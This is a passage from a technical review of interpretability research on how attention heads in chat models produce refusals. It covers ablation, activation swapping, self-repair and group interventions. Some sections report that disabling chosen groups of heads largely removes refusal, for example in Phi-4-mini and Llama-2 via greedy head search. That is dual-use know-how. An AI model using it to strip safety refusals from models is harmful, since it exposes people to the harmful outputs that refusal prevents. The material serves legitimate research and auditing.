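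Now suppose that forty heads each add 0.25. The total is again 10, but removing one head lowers it by only 0.25, and the auditor would have to remove 17 heads before the model answered. If the auditor measures only the refusal rate, removing one head gives a null result in both models. A continuous measure such as the score distinguishes them, because it falls by 1 in the ten-head model and by 0.25 in the forty-head model. Frank found that single-head effects weaken with model size, as one would expect if larger models spread the same signal over more heads, though other explanations are possible.

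The margin above the threshold also matters. On a borderline prompt where the ten heads add only 0.65 each, the total is 6.5, and removing one head lowers it to 5.85, which is below the threshold. That head is necessary for refusing this prompt but not for refusing a more blatant one. Single-head effects are therefore hard to find on prompts that the model always refuses by a wide margin, and a refusal rate of 100% doesn't show how wide the margin is.

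### Self-repair

In the redundancy example, the remaining heads' outputs stay the same after the removal. Sometimes, though, later components change their output in a way that makes up for part of the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. McGrath and colleagues demonstrated it in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. In the examples they show, disabling one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the right answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network at random during training, which might cause it to learn to compensate, but this model was not trained that way.

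MLP blocks also contributed to the repair. Some of them normally lower the score of the answer that the attention layers favour, and they lowered it less once the researchers had disabled an attention layer. For instance, if an early head adds 1 to a score and a later block subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text (*resample ablation*) and compared two quantities, the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own direct contribution to it:

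self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 directly to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied so much from token to token that, for some heads, the direct contribution hardly predicted the effect of removal. Occasionally, later components overcompensated, and the correct token became more likely after the removal.

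Part of this repair is a by-product of normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before removal and S′ the divisor after it, and nothing else changes, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(direct effect)

If a logit is 10, a head contributes 0.5 to it and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda suggest, as a rough indication, that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. The problem should be smaller for a refusal-minus-answer score, because the rescaling acts on the difference between two logits. If that difference is 2 and the head contributes 0.5 to it, the same calculation gives a change of −0.47,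 close to the full contribution.

Neither of these papers measured refusal. Frank's knockout of gate heads, a true zero ablation, provides some relevant figures because he recorded how later heads' contributions to the refusal-minus-answer score changed. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing L17.H17 reduced the contributions of five later heads by 0.060 in total and increased that of the sixth, L22.H6, by 0.018. In Phi-4-mini, zeroing L13.H7 clearly reduced the contributions of three of five later heads, by 0.15 to 0.26 each, and increased that of L16.H13, the strongest amplifier, by 0.06. Frank interprets the rise in L16.H13 as a sign of partial redundancy.

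Those increases could be self-repair, but they are small compared with the losses, and most of these heads contributed less. The increase for L22.H6 is also ambiguous, because Frank's earlier version described it as a head that works against refusal. If it is, its higher figure may mean only that it had less to oppose. Estimating self-repair properly would require the change in the whole score, but the published figures cover only five or six heads per model.

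The formula above also works poorly for gate heads, because it measures the repair of a head's *direct* contribution, and L17.H17 makes almost none. If removing a gate weakens the later heads that depend on it, the formula gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. The repair that would matter most for a gate is another head starting to trigger the same amplifiers. To detect that, an auditor would have to zero the gate and then look for heads whose removal has a larger effect than before.

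### Damage from the intervention itself

An ablation can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. The later layers never received such inputs in training, so their response may reveal little about how the model normally works. Rushing and Nanda suspect that some apparent self-repair is only an artifact of these unfamiliar inputs.

Zero ablation is especially prone to the problem because it alters the size of the residual stream most. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, the researchers looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head contributed most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been raising it too. The researchers recommend avoiding zero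 ablation, or holding the divisor fixed while disabling the head.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output, which later layers may rely on regardless of the prompt. If zeroing a head breaks refusal but replacing its output with a mean over harmless prompts does not, refusal probably depended on that constant part rather than on a signal about harm. Mean ablation can still be unnatural, because the average of many activations may be one that no prompt produces. The directional intervention at strength 5 is also problematic because it shifts the head's signal along q five times as far as removing that signal would.

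To tell a head's specific effect from the general damage of removing any head, auditors can disable random heads at similar depths and compare the results. Frank did this in Qwen3-8B with 20 prompt pairs. Zeroing the gate head, L17.H17, suppressed the later heads by 10.5% on average, while zeroing ten random heads one at a time suppressed them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The average random head therefore produced more than a third as much suppression as the gate.

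The gate still stands out, but ten controls can't give strong statistical support. If L17.H17 were no different from the others, it would have a one in eleven chance of ranking first. Frank calls the test exploratory. Removing a head with a larger output also disturbs later layers more, so a stricter test would go beyond matching depth and use random heads whose removal changes the residual stream about as much as removing L17.H17 does.

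### Not necessary and not involved

A head is *necessary* for a refusal if the refusal fails without it. It is *involved* if its output helps produce the refusal when the model runs normally. Every head in the ten-head example is involved, but none is necessary. If disabling a head doesn't change the refusal rate, an auditor can conclude that the head is not necessary for refusal on those prompts, within the precision of the sample, but the result is not evidence that the head is uninvolved.

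The null results count against a circuit that fails when one head or layer is removed. Kwon also takes them as evidence against a compact circuit of heads or layers, but such a circuit could produce the same results. If the ten heads of the example sat in five layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, two in each, removing one head would leave a score of 9 and disabling a whole layer would leave 8. Both tests would come out null, even though only 3% of the model's heads produced the refusal. Kwon's removal of several layers at once could have exposed such a circuit, but the model began producing nonsense first. Testing every combination of heads is impractical, since there are about 35 billion ways to choose five heads from 336.

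If removing a head reduces refusal, the auditor can conclude that refusal on those prompts depends on the head being in something like its normal state, provided that replies stay coherent, harmless requests still get normal answers, and removing comparable heads does not have the same effect. In Llama 2, L2.H26 comes close to meeting these conditions. Even so, the result does not show that the head determines whether the model refuses, because removing a head that only passes on the subject of the request could have the same effect.

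If removing a head does not change the refusal rate, the most useful follow-up is to use a continuous measure instead, such as the refusal-minus-answer score. A fall from 10 to 9 would show that the head is involved, even though the model still refuses. If the score does not change either, the head may be uninvolved, or later components may have compensated for its removal. Recording each later component's contribution before and after the removal would help distinguish these two explanations.

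## Swapping activations between matched prompts

Removing a head can put the model in a state that no prompt would produce. Swapping in the head's activation from the matched prompt avoids part of this problem, because the model did produce that activation. Swapping is also a narrower test, because it removes only what distinguishes the head's activation on the sensitive prompt from its activation on the control, whereas zeroing the head removes everything it writes.

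### Testing a hypothesis about the model

Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts developed the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model with named variables and proposes which part of the network stores each one. The simplest such model of refusal has one variable, H, which is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 otherwise, and it outputs a refusal when H is 1.

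If a certain head stores H, as the researcher proposes, copying its activation from a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one should have the same effect as setting H to 0, and the model should answer. The opposite swap should make the model refuse the harmless prompt. The more often the model's output matches these predictions over many pairs of prompts, the better supported the proposal is.

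Most work on refusal uses activation patching, a looser relative of this test in which the researcher copies an activation and measures how much some score changes. According to *Interchange Interventions & DAS*, a page of explanatory notes, patching copies a vector at a chosen site, while a researcher who runs an interchange intervention also claims that part of the activation behaves like a specific causal variable. To find that part, researchers can use distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activation and swaps only a few of the rotated coordinates, leaving the model unchanged.

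In 2023, Arditi and Obeso used patching to look for the activations behind refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, a few months before they and their colleagues described the refusal direction. Frank takes the name "interchange" from Geiger and colleagues, but he swaps a head's whole activation and measures a graded effect, so his procedure is closer to patching. By Geiger and colleagues' stricter standard, swapping a head that stored the decision to refuse would flip the model's reply, whereas the heads he identified closed between 1% and 8% of a gap in likelihood.

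### The procedure and its two scores

Take the pair of questions about Tiananmen Square (s) and the Berlin Wall (c), and a head h. The October revision describes these steps:

1. The model writes a short continuation of the Berlin Wall prompt, choosing the most probable token each time.
2. The auditor runs both prompts and stores the head's activation at every token position.
3. The auditor runs the Tiananmen prompt again, overwriting the head's activations with those from the Berlin Wall run, and measures how improbable the Berlin continuation is there.
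4. The auditor does the reverse, running the Berlin Wall prompt with the head's activations from the Tiananmen run, and measures the same continuation.

The overwriting covers only the prompt. While the model processes the continuation, the head works normally.

With ℓ as before, the average of −log P(token) over the continuation, and "h ← c" meaning that the head's activations come from the control run, the two scores for a pair are

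N = ℓ(s) − ℓ(s; h ← c)

S = ℓ(c; h ← s) − ℓ(c)

N is the *necessity* score and S is the *sufficiency* score. Frank averages each over all pairs and divides the result by the average baseline gap, G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c).

For example, suppose the continuation has an ℓ of 4.4 after the sensitive prompt and 0.4 after the control, so the gap is 4.0. If inserting the control activation lowers ℓ from 4.4 to 4.2, necessity is 0.2, or 5% of the gap. If inserting the sensitive activation raises ℓ from 0.4 to 0.5, sufficiency is 0.1, or 2.5% of the gap.

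The terms "necessity" and "sufficiency" suggest more than the scores measure. A head with a necessity of 5% need not be necessary in the ordinary sense, since the model may well still refuse without it. A positive sufficiency score means that the continuation has become less likely after the control prompt, which can happen without a refusal becoming more likely.

Frank treats a head as a candidate gate if its necessity and sufficiency scores are both positive, because its activation can push the model in either direction. He treats a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a candidate amplifier. He expects an amplifier's activation from the sensitive run to do little in the control run, because the rest of the circuit is not active there.

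### Three candidate gates

Frank ran his full analysis on three models, with 120 pairs each. The last column shows how many of the later heads he selected for comparison contributed less to the refusal-minus-answer score when he set the gate's output to zero.

| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
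| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

These effects are small. Under the revision's definitions, the published figures for Qwen3-8B imply an average gap of about 4.9 in log-probability per token. A typical token of the control continuation is therefore about 133 times less probable after the sensitive prompt than after the control prompt. Inserting L17.H17's activation from the control prompt reduces that factor to about 126.

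Frank tested whether the small effect of L17.H17 was consistent across prompt pairs. He multiplied the head's average necessity by its average sufficiency, counting a negative average as zero, so the product is positive only if both averages are. He then built 10,000 artificial datasets by reversing the signs of both scores for a random selection of pairs. If the swap had no consistent direction, the real product should be close to a typical artificial one. It was about 70 times the artificial average, and none of the 10,000 artificial products reached it. Because he had tested ten heads, he also compared L17.H17 with the largest product among the ten in each artificial dataset, and again none reached it. This gives a p-value of about 0.0001, the smallest that 10,000 draws allow.

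So the effect of L17.H17 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test assumes that the pairs are independent. Qwen3-8B's 120 pairs come from 15 topics with eight pairs each, and a head that responds to one question about Tibet will probably respond to another. Reversing the signs of all eight pairs in a topic together would account for this. Fifteen topics give 32,768 possible sign patterns, enough to reach a p-value well below 0.001 if the effect holds across topics.

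The test also covers only the ten heads on Frank's shortlist, so it cannot show that L17.H17 is the strongest gate in the model. The earlier version of the paper reported that the interchange ranking was perfectly stable under resampling, with a Jaccard index of 1.0 for the top ten heads. That figure is no evidence of stability, because when only ten heads are tested, the top ten are always the same.

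In the earlier version, L17.H17 had the highest combined score of the ten heads, 64% above the runner-up, L22.H7. Their necessity scores were close, at 1.1% and 0.8%. The case for calling L17.H17 a gate and L22.H7 an amplifier therefore depends heavily on sufficiency, and L17.H17's sufficiency score is only a third of one percent.

### Which later heads depend on the gate

Swapping a head's activations can show that the head affects the score, but not by what route, so Frank used the knockouts to look for it. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing L17.H17 cut the contributions of the five suppressed heads by 5% to 26%, according to the earlier version. In the revision, the 95% intervals exclude zero for all five, but only barely for L22.H4 and L23.H3.

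Those intervals treat each head separately, so the more heads an auditor tests, the more likely one is to appear suppressed by chance. Widening the intervals to account for the number of later heads in each model, using a normal approximation, leaves three clearly suppressed heads in Qwen3-8B (L22.H5, L22.H7 and L23.H2), two in Phi-4-mini and two in Gemma-2-2B. The dependence still holds, but in somewhat fewer heads. The earlier version counted three of five heads as suppressed in Gemma, but Frank now attributes the change in one of them, the layer-12 head, to normalisation.

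Frank compared the gate with ten random heads only in Qwen3-8B. Zeroing the gate suppressed later heads by 10.5%, while zeroing a random head suppressed them by 3.9% on average, which puts the gate about three standard deviations above the random average. General damage from zeroing a head is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may explain a good part of it.

The swap shows that the gate, L17.H17, affects the likelihood of the continuation, and the knockout shows that some later heads, the amplifiers, depend on the gate. Neither shows that the gate affects likelihood through the amplifiers. An auditor could test this by swapping the gate's activation while holding the amplifiers at their original values. If the gate works through the amplifiers, most of its effect should disappear. If the effect remains, the gate must act by another route, perhaps through the MLP blocks.

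### What moves the likelihood

The interchange score includes anything that changes how likely the control continuation is, and refusal is only one possible cause. Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts by the automated count, so on most pairs the gap measures the difference between two answers.

A head that carries only the subject of the question could score well under these conditions, because replacing its "Tiananmen" activation with its "Berlin" activation would make a sentence about the Berlin Wall slightly more likely. L17.H17 attends to punctuation on the controls, which is evidence against this explanation, since a head that only passed on the subject should attend to "Berlin" there. Swapping activations between two uncontroversial prompts, such as the Berlin Wall question and one about the Bastille, would be a more direct test. If L17.H17 also closed 1% of the gap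 between those prompts, its score on the political pairs would be weak evidence that it responds to political sensitivity.

Sufficiency has its own bias toward positive scores. The continuation consists of the tokens that were most probable after the control prompt, so almost any disturbance to that run can make them less probable, which counts as positive sufficiency. The sign-reversal test does not account for this, because it assumes that positive and negative scores would be equally common if the head had no real effect. Necessity is less affected, because there is no particular reason for a random disturbance to make an unlikely continuation more likely, and this is a good argument for requiring both scores. A further safeguard would be to insert the head's activation from a second, unrelated control prompt and count only the sufficiency that the sensitive prompt's activation adds beyond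 that.

The likelihood measure also makes sufficiency look smaller than necessity when the underlying effect is the same. Suppose a swap shifts a token's score, relative to its alternatives, by 0.1. If the token has a probability of 1%, as it might after the sensitive prompt, its −log P changes by about 0.099. If it has a probability of 80%, as it might after the control, the change is only about 0.021. The same shift would produce nearly five times as much necessity as sufficiency. Gemma-2-2B's gate scores about six times as high on necessity as on sufficiency, and Qwen3-8B's about three times as high. Much of this imbalance could therefore come from the measure. The distortion should affect all heads in a model roughly equally, which makes comparisons between heads safer than the absolute figures.

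On these grounds, Phi-4-mini's L13.H7 is the best supported of the three, because it scores about equally in both directions even though the measure tends to shrink one of the scores. It is also the head with behavioural evidence, which is discouraging, since intervening on it alone left 32 of 33 replies as refusals.

There is also some doubt about what Frank measured. The earlier version describes swapping the head's activation only at the last token of the prompt and scoring the change in attribution towards refusal. The revision describes swapping it at every position the two prompts share and scoring the likelihood of the continuation. Both versions report the same necessity figures, to one decimal place, for all nine models in the earlier panel. Such different procedures are unlikely to agree so closely, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

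The revision's account is more detailed and may correct the earlier one. The difference affects what the result means, because a swap at the last token tests only what the head writes just before the reply begins, while a swap at all positions also changes what it writes on the word "Tiananmen", which later heads can read. Anyone building on the figures should check the code Frank has released for his measurements to see which procedure produced them.

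### Detection heads and refusal heads in six models

Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, independently found larger effects, using a different endpoint and a group of heads instead of one. They studied six chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that are equal in length and differ in one word, such as requests to explain how to make a bomb and how to make a model. These prompts match much more closely than those about Tiananmen Square and the Berlin Wall, and all six models can be expected to treat the two requests differently. On a standard set of harmful requests, an automated classifier judged at least 99% of replies safe in five of the models and 64% in Guanaco-7B.

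Chu and colleagues first looked for *detection heads*. For each head, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to the word that differed between the harmful and neutral prompts. The heads whose attention to that word rose most from the neutral prompt to the harmful one were the detection heads. They then computed a refusal direction for each layer by subtracting the average residual stream during replies to neutral prompts from the average during replies to harmful ones. The *refusal heads* were those that wrote strongly along this direction while the model was replying to a harmful prompt.

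The experiment itself swaps the outputs of the detection heads between the two prompts of a pair and records how much the refusal heads write along the refusal direction. If R is that amount, the two effects are

forward = [R(harmful) − R(harmful; detection ← neutral)] / [R(harmful) − R(neutral)]

backward = [R(neutral; detection ← harmful) − R(neutral)] / [R(harmful) − R(neutral)]

Forward corresponds to necessity and backward to sufficiency.

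| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |

In five of the six models, the detection heads' output clearly influences the refusal heads in both directions. This is good evidence that the refusal heads respond to something the detection heads write.

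Chu and colleagues say the swap rules out a shared upstream cause, in which both groups of heads merely respond to the same earlier signal. Their ablations had already made that unlikely, since zeroing the detection heads reduced the refusal heads' contribution far more than zeroing the same number of random heads. If the two groups shared only a cause, removing one would leave the other unchanged. The swap adds a test with activations the model produces itself and a test in the opposite direction, from harmless to harmful.

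Llama-3-8B is an exception. Its replies to plain harmful requests were all judged safe, yet replacing the detection heads' output hardly affected its refusal heads. The baseline difference between harmful and neutral prompts was also smaller. The researchers suggest that its pathway is more diffuse or partly bypasses the heads they identified. Their method of finding detection heads may also work less well on this model, because a head can pass on information about harm without attending directly from the last token to the harmful word.

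The percentages are not comparable with Frank's. A group of heads should have a larger effect than one head, and what was measured is much closer to the intervention. Chu and colleagues chose the refusal heads because these heads write along the refusal direction, then measured how much the heads write along it. They did not score whether the swap made the models answer harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and a 35% drop in the refusal heads' contribution could leave every refusal unchanged.

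In all six models the backward effect is larger than the forward one, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 excluding Llama-3-8B. Refusal heads that can draw on several sources would produce this pattern. If either of two signals is enough for a full response, removing one on a harmful prompt, where both are present, changes nothing, while adding one on a harmless prompt has the full effect. If the heads needed both signals, removing either would abolish the response and adding one would do nothing.

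Frank found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with more necessity than sufficiency, although his measure tends to produce that imbalance by itself. His rule for telling gates from amplifiers can also fail when two signals are required, as in the example. An early head that supplies one of them would show necessity without sufficiency, so the rule would label it an amplifier. A head's position and the results of knocking it out are better guides to its role than the ratio of its two scores.

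### Cost and gradient approximations

Frank's formula for the number of runs interchange requires, 4nK for n pairs and K heads, counts two unaltered runs and two swaps for every pair and head. With 120 pairs, that is 4,800 runs for ten heads, or 552,960 for every head in Qwen3-8B. The unaltered runs are the same for every head, so an auditor can reuse them and nearly halve these totals, to 2,640 and 276,720. Testing every head is then feasible for a model of this size with enough hardware, but it still takes about 105 times as many runs as testing ten. The number of heads grows with model size, and so does the compute needed for each run.

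A cheaper alternative, usually called *attribution patching*, replaces the swap with an estimate from the model's gradient. The gradient of ℓ with respect to a head's activation z gives the rate at which ℓ would change if the auditor nudged each entry of z. If ℓ changed at that rate all the way from the sensitive activation to the control activation, the scores would be

N ≈ (z_s − z_c) · ∇ℓ(s)

S ≈ (z_s − z_c) · ∇ℓ(c)

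where z_s and z_c are the head's activations on the two prompts, ∇ℓ(s) and ∇ℓ(c) are the gradients in the sensitive and control runs, and the products are summed over token positions. One backward pass through the model yields the gradient for every head at once. Both scores for all 1,152 heads therefore need only two forward and two backward passes per pair, or 480 passes for 120 pairs.

The estimate is accurate when the model's response to the change is roughly linear. It is likely to fail for a head that works through other heads, because attention weights come from a function that flattens out at both ends. For example, if a later head is choosing between two tokens and the score difference is 6 in favour of the first, it gives that token 99.75% of its attention. If swapping the gate's activation changes the difference to −6, the later head's attention moves almost entirely to the other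 token, a shift of 99.5 percentage points. But the curve is nearly flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a shift of about 3 points. An auditor who ranked heads by the estimate would miss this gate.

A second error arises when a head's effects along different routes nearly cancel. Suppose a head adds 1.00 to a score directly and subtracts 0.95 through later heads, for a net effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 1.045 = −0.045, which has the wrong sign. Self-repair, in which later components offset what an earlier one contributes, creates this kind of near-cancellation.

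Auditors can reduce the first error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations, though each added point requires more computation. A more basic precaution is to use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist, then run true swaps on the shortlisted heads and a random sample of the rest. The random sample shows how often the estimate misses a head that matters. This approach could also show whether any of the 1,142 heads that Frank did not swap does better than L17.H17.

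### What the choice of pair leaves out

Interchange measures only what differs between the two prompts. If a head writes the same output on both, swapping it changes nothing, and both of its scores are zero even if the model could not refuse without it. A head that signals the end of the user's turn might be of this kind. Zhao and colleagues found that omitting the closing template tokens makes models refuse less, but those tokens are identical in every matched pair. Ablation can reveal such a head, which is a reason to use both methods.

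The choice of control prompt therefore determines what counts as part of the circuit. Suppose a head detects accusations against political leaders in general, and the model becomes more guarded as a result. Frank's pair asks whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether Vladimir Putin is. The head would respond to both questions, so the swap would miss it, even though it may be part of the mechanism the auditor is looking for. A looser control, such as a question about a football manager, would reveal the head, along with many others that have nothing to do with sensitivity. Testing the same heads against two sets of controls, one closely matched and one loosely matched, would show which findings depend on the choice of control.

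Prompts of unequal length can also misalign the swap. Frank's revised procedure swaps activations at every position that both prompts have. If "Tiananmen Square" takes two more tokens than "Berlin Wall" and the code counts from the start of the prompt, every position after the name holds a different word in the two runs. The swap then puts the head's activation for one word onto another, and it doesn't replace the activations at the last two positions of the longer prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at those final positions are organised by refusal, so a misaligned swap could disturb the middle of the prompt and leave the most relevant part untouched. The equal-length pairs that Chu and colleagues used avoid this.

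Even a well-aligned swap creates a mixture of activations that no prompt would produce. When L17.H17 receives its control activation in a run on the Tiananmen prompt, the residual stream from layers 15 and 16 still carries the signal for sensitive content. Later heads then receive conflicting signals about whether the question is sensitive. They might rely on the remaining sensitivity signal, so that the swap understates what L17.H17 normally does, or they might respond in a way they never would to a real prompt. Swapping the head's activation between two sensitive questions on the same topic would help separate these effects from the one being measured. Both activations should then carry the same sensitivity signal, so any change in the score must come from other differences between the questions or from the mixing itself.

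## Intervening on groups of heads, directions and features

When several heads contribute to refusal, an auditor may need to alter several of them together to change the model's replies. Frank tried this on Phi-4-mini and had people, rather than a program, judge the replies.

### Ten heads in Phi-4-mini

Frank gave the model 120 harmful requests under each of six conditions he had fixed in advance, producing 720 replies. Two raters judged 33 replies per condition without knowing which condition each reply came from. They agreed on 194 of the 198, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.948 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). A third rater settled the other four.

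| Heads altered | Refusals | Change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | | |
| L13.H7, the gate | 32 of 33 | −3.0 | −15.3 to +7.7 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 | −9.1 | −23.6 to +2.9 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 | −9.1 | −23.6 to +2.9 |
| Ten top-ranked heads across layers | 8 of 33 | −75.8 | −87.2 to −56.0 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 | −57.6 | −72.8 to −37.8 |

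The fall in refusals with ten heads altered is far too large to be chance. Fifteen prompts had labelled replies from both the unaltered model and this condition, and 11 of them changed from refusal to non-refusal. The counts for the smaller interventions don't rule out sizeable effects. The interval for L13.H7 includes a fall of 15 points, so altering this head could end about one refusal in seven and a sample of 33 might not reveal it. For each within-layer group, a fall of nearly 24 points remains possible.

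Frank reads the result as evidence that control over refusal is distributed across layers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading the heads across layers, because the ten-head group is also larger than the within-layer groups and he chose its members by rank. Ten highly ranked heads from a single layer would be a fairer comparison. None of the six conditions altered ten random heads either. Altering seven heads in layer 16 left 30 refusals out of 33, which is some evidence that disturbing a handful of heads does not by itself break refusal. The raters also recorded only whether a reply was a refusal. An incoherent reply would count as a non-refusal, so the figures don't show how many of the 25 non-refusals answered the request.

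Frank cut the labelling task from 720 replies to 198 after the first rater had attempted 320. He chose replies by their place in the rater's packet, whether the prompt pair was available, and the condition. He did not use the text or the labels, though he had seen the first rater's overall counts while checking files. He calls this a post hoc validation subset. Selecting replies this way is unlikely to produce a 76-point fall, and an earlier automated screen of 30 replies per condition gave a similar pattern for the conditions it covered: 30 refusals at baseline, 30 with L13.H7 altered, 28 with the layer-13 group altered and 18 with the 26-head group altered.

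The result does not hold for Gemma-2-2B. When Frank altered all his groups of heads at once in that model, refusals fell only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30 by an automated count. The 95% interval for the change, calculated as in the table, runs from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of 8, which rules out an effect like the one in Phi. Yet Gemma's gate has the highest necessity score of the twelve models Frank tested, 8.45% of the baseline gap. A high score on an internal endpoint evidently predicts poorly how a group intervention will change the replies.

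Frank found a similar mismatch within Phi-4-mini. Across 96 altered replies, he compared the change in one projection of the residual stream with whether the model still refused. The correlation was 0.43 across all conditions but −0.09 within conditions (95% interval −0.38 to 0.22). The projection separates strong interventions from weak ones, but there is no evidence that it predicts which prompts the model will stop refusing. The within-condition correlation is uncertain because refusal barely varied in three of the five conditions.

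### Choosing the members of a group

The simplest way to choose a group is to score each component separately and take the highest-scoring ones. This works badly when components can replace one another, because each then scores low when tested alone. It can also group components with opposing effects. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, ranked neurons in MLP blocks by how much their activity changed between two versions of a prompt, regardless of whether each neuron increased or reduced refusal. Disabling the top 50 had less effect than disabling the top 10, because the larger group included neurons whose effects partly cancelled. Such cancellation may also explain why Frank's 26-head group reduced refusal less than his ten-head group, although the difference (14 versus 8 refusals out of 33) could be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

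Frank took the heads in two of his groups from a single layer. Grouping heads this way requires no search, but it tests a particular layer and will miss any circuit whose members are in different layers.

Sahara, the greedy search algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, adds one head at a time. Each round tries every remaining head together with those already chosen and keeps the one that most changes the model's internal representation of a set of harmful prompts. Choosing three heads in Llama-2-7b-chat this way takes about 3,000 evaluations, whereas testing every possible trio would take 178 million. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of harmful prompts answered, by group size, with MaliciousInstruct first and JailbreakBench second. Zhou and colleagues used Sahara to choose groups for a whole prompt set and Ships, their single-prompt score, to choose groups for individual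 prompts.

| Operation and choice of group | 1 head | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened attention, one group for the set | +63 / +58 | +68 / +65 | +72 / +68 | +70 / +62 | +66 / +63 |
| Output near zero, one group for the set | +1 / −1 | +2 / 0 | +2 / −1 | +1 / 0 | +3 / 0 |
| Flattened attention, chosen per prompt | +66 / +62 | +28 / +46 | +33 / +39 | +48 / +52 | +56 / +52 |
| Output near zero, chosen per prompt | +7 / +3 | +20 / +18 | +32 / +41 | +24 / +45 | +28 / +44 |

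With flattened attention and one group of heads for the whole set, the first head accounts for most of the effect, and the second and third together add about 10 points. The effect declines as more heads are removed. Zhou and colleagues found that removing too many heads makes the model write nonsense, which their scoring counts as a failure to answer.

The last row is the best evidence of redundancy in the table. Nearly zeroing one head has little effect, but nearly zeroing three raises the share answered by 32 and 41 points, much more than three times the effect of one. The same operation does almost nothing when the same group of heads is used for every prompt. Perhaps the heads that matter differ from prompt to prompt, or Sahara's criterion, a change in internal representation, picks the wrong heads for this operation. The third row shows that larger groups don't always have larger effects.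 Flattening the attention of a second head cut the increase on MaliciousInstruct from 66 to 28 points.

Greedy search can also miss pairs of heads that are exact substitutes. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so the first round gives no reason to choose either, and the search may never try removing both.

A fourth method uses an optimiser to choose which heads to adjust. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this to strengthen refusal in an otherwise frozen model. For each chosen head, it also learns a rule that makes the head's output larger or smaller depending on the head's own state. The paper tests the system on five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using harmful prompts, most of them written to get past a model's refusal training. Rejection peaked when the system adjusted about 20–30% of the heads. On average, the models rejected 71% of these prompts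 when unaltered, 81.7% with 1% of heads adjusted and 98.1% with 20% adjusted. In the runs with 30 training examples, they rejected 92.3% with every head adjusted, compared with 96.6% with 20% adjusted.

Adjusting a fifth of the heads only slightly reduced the share of harmless instructions the models answered, from 99% to about 97%. On harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 8.6% to 10.1% with 30 training examples and to 13.0% with 120, so a little of the gain probably comes from the models refusing more in general.

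In a model with 1,000 heads, a fifth is 200 heads, twenty times as many as in Frank's Phi group. The two results don't conflict, because an optimiser that is free to rescale heads can use ones that normally play no part in refusal. Obidov and colleagues also used ASGuard's procedure to select a fifth of the heads and trained only the scaling, which still gave 94.7%, so the choice of heads seems to matter less than the scaling. Choosing a fifth of the heads at random would test this better. Learned selection finds heads that an engineer can use to strengthen refusal, but they may not be the heads that normally produce it.

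### More or less than the sum of the parts

Frank also ran an interchange that swapped the activations of a group of ten heads across five layers, chosen because they push towards refusal. Over 120 pairs, their joint necessity was 3.31 times that of the gate alone. He does not report the figures needed to tell whether this is more or less than the sum of the ten separate effects. With the gate's necessity set to 1, the group exceeds the sum only if the other nine heads average less than 0.26. In Qwen3-8B, the strongest amplifier's necessity was about 0.7 of the gate's. If the group contained those two heads and Frank used the same endpoint, the remaining eight would have to average less than about 0.2 for the group to exceed the sum.

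The effect of removing a group of heads can differ from the sum of their individual effects, depending on how the heads interact. Suppose head B writes 1 unit towards refusal, but only when it receives a signal from head A. Removing either head reduces refusal by 1 unit, and so does removing both, so the group effect is smaller than the sum of 2. Now suppose that either head alone is enough to produce the unit. Removing one has no effect and removing both reduces refusal by 1 unit, so the group effect is larger than the sum of 0. A gate with amplifiers behind it resembles the first case, and a set of interchangeable heads resembles the second. In a circuit with both features, the two deviations could cancel by chance and make the effects exactly additive, so the ratio of group effect to sum for a single group is weak evidence about structure.

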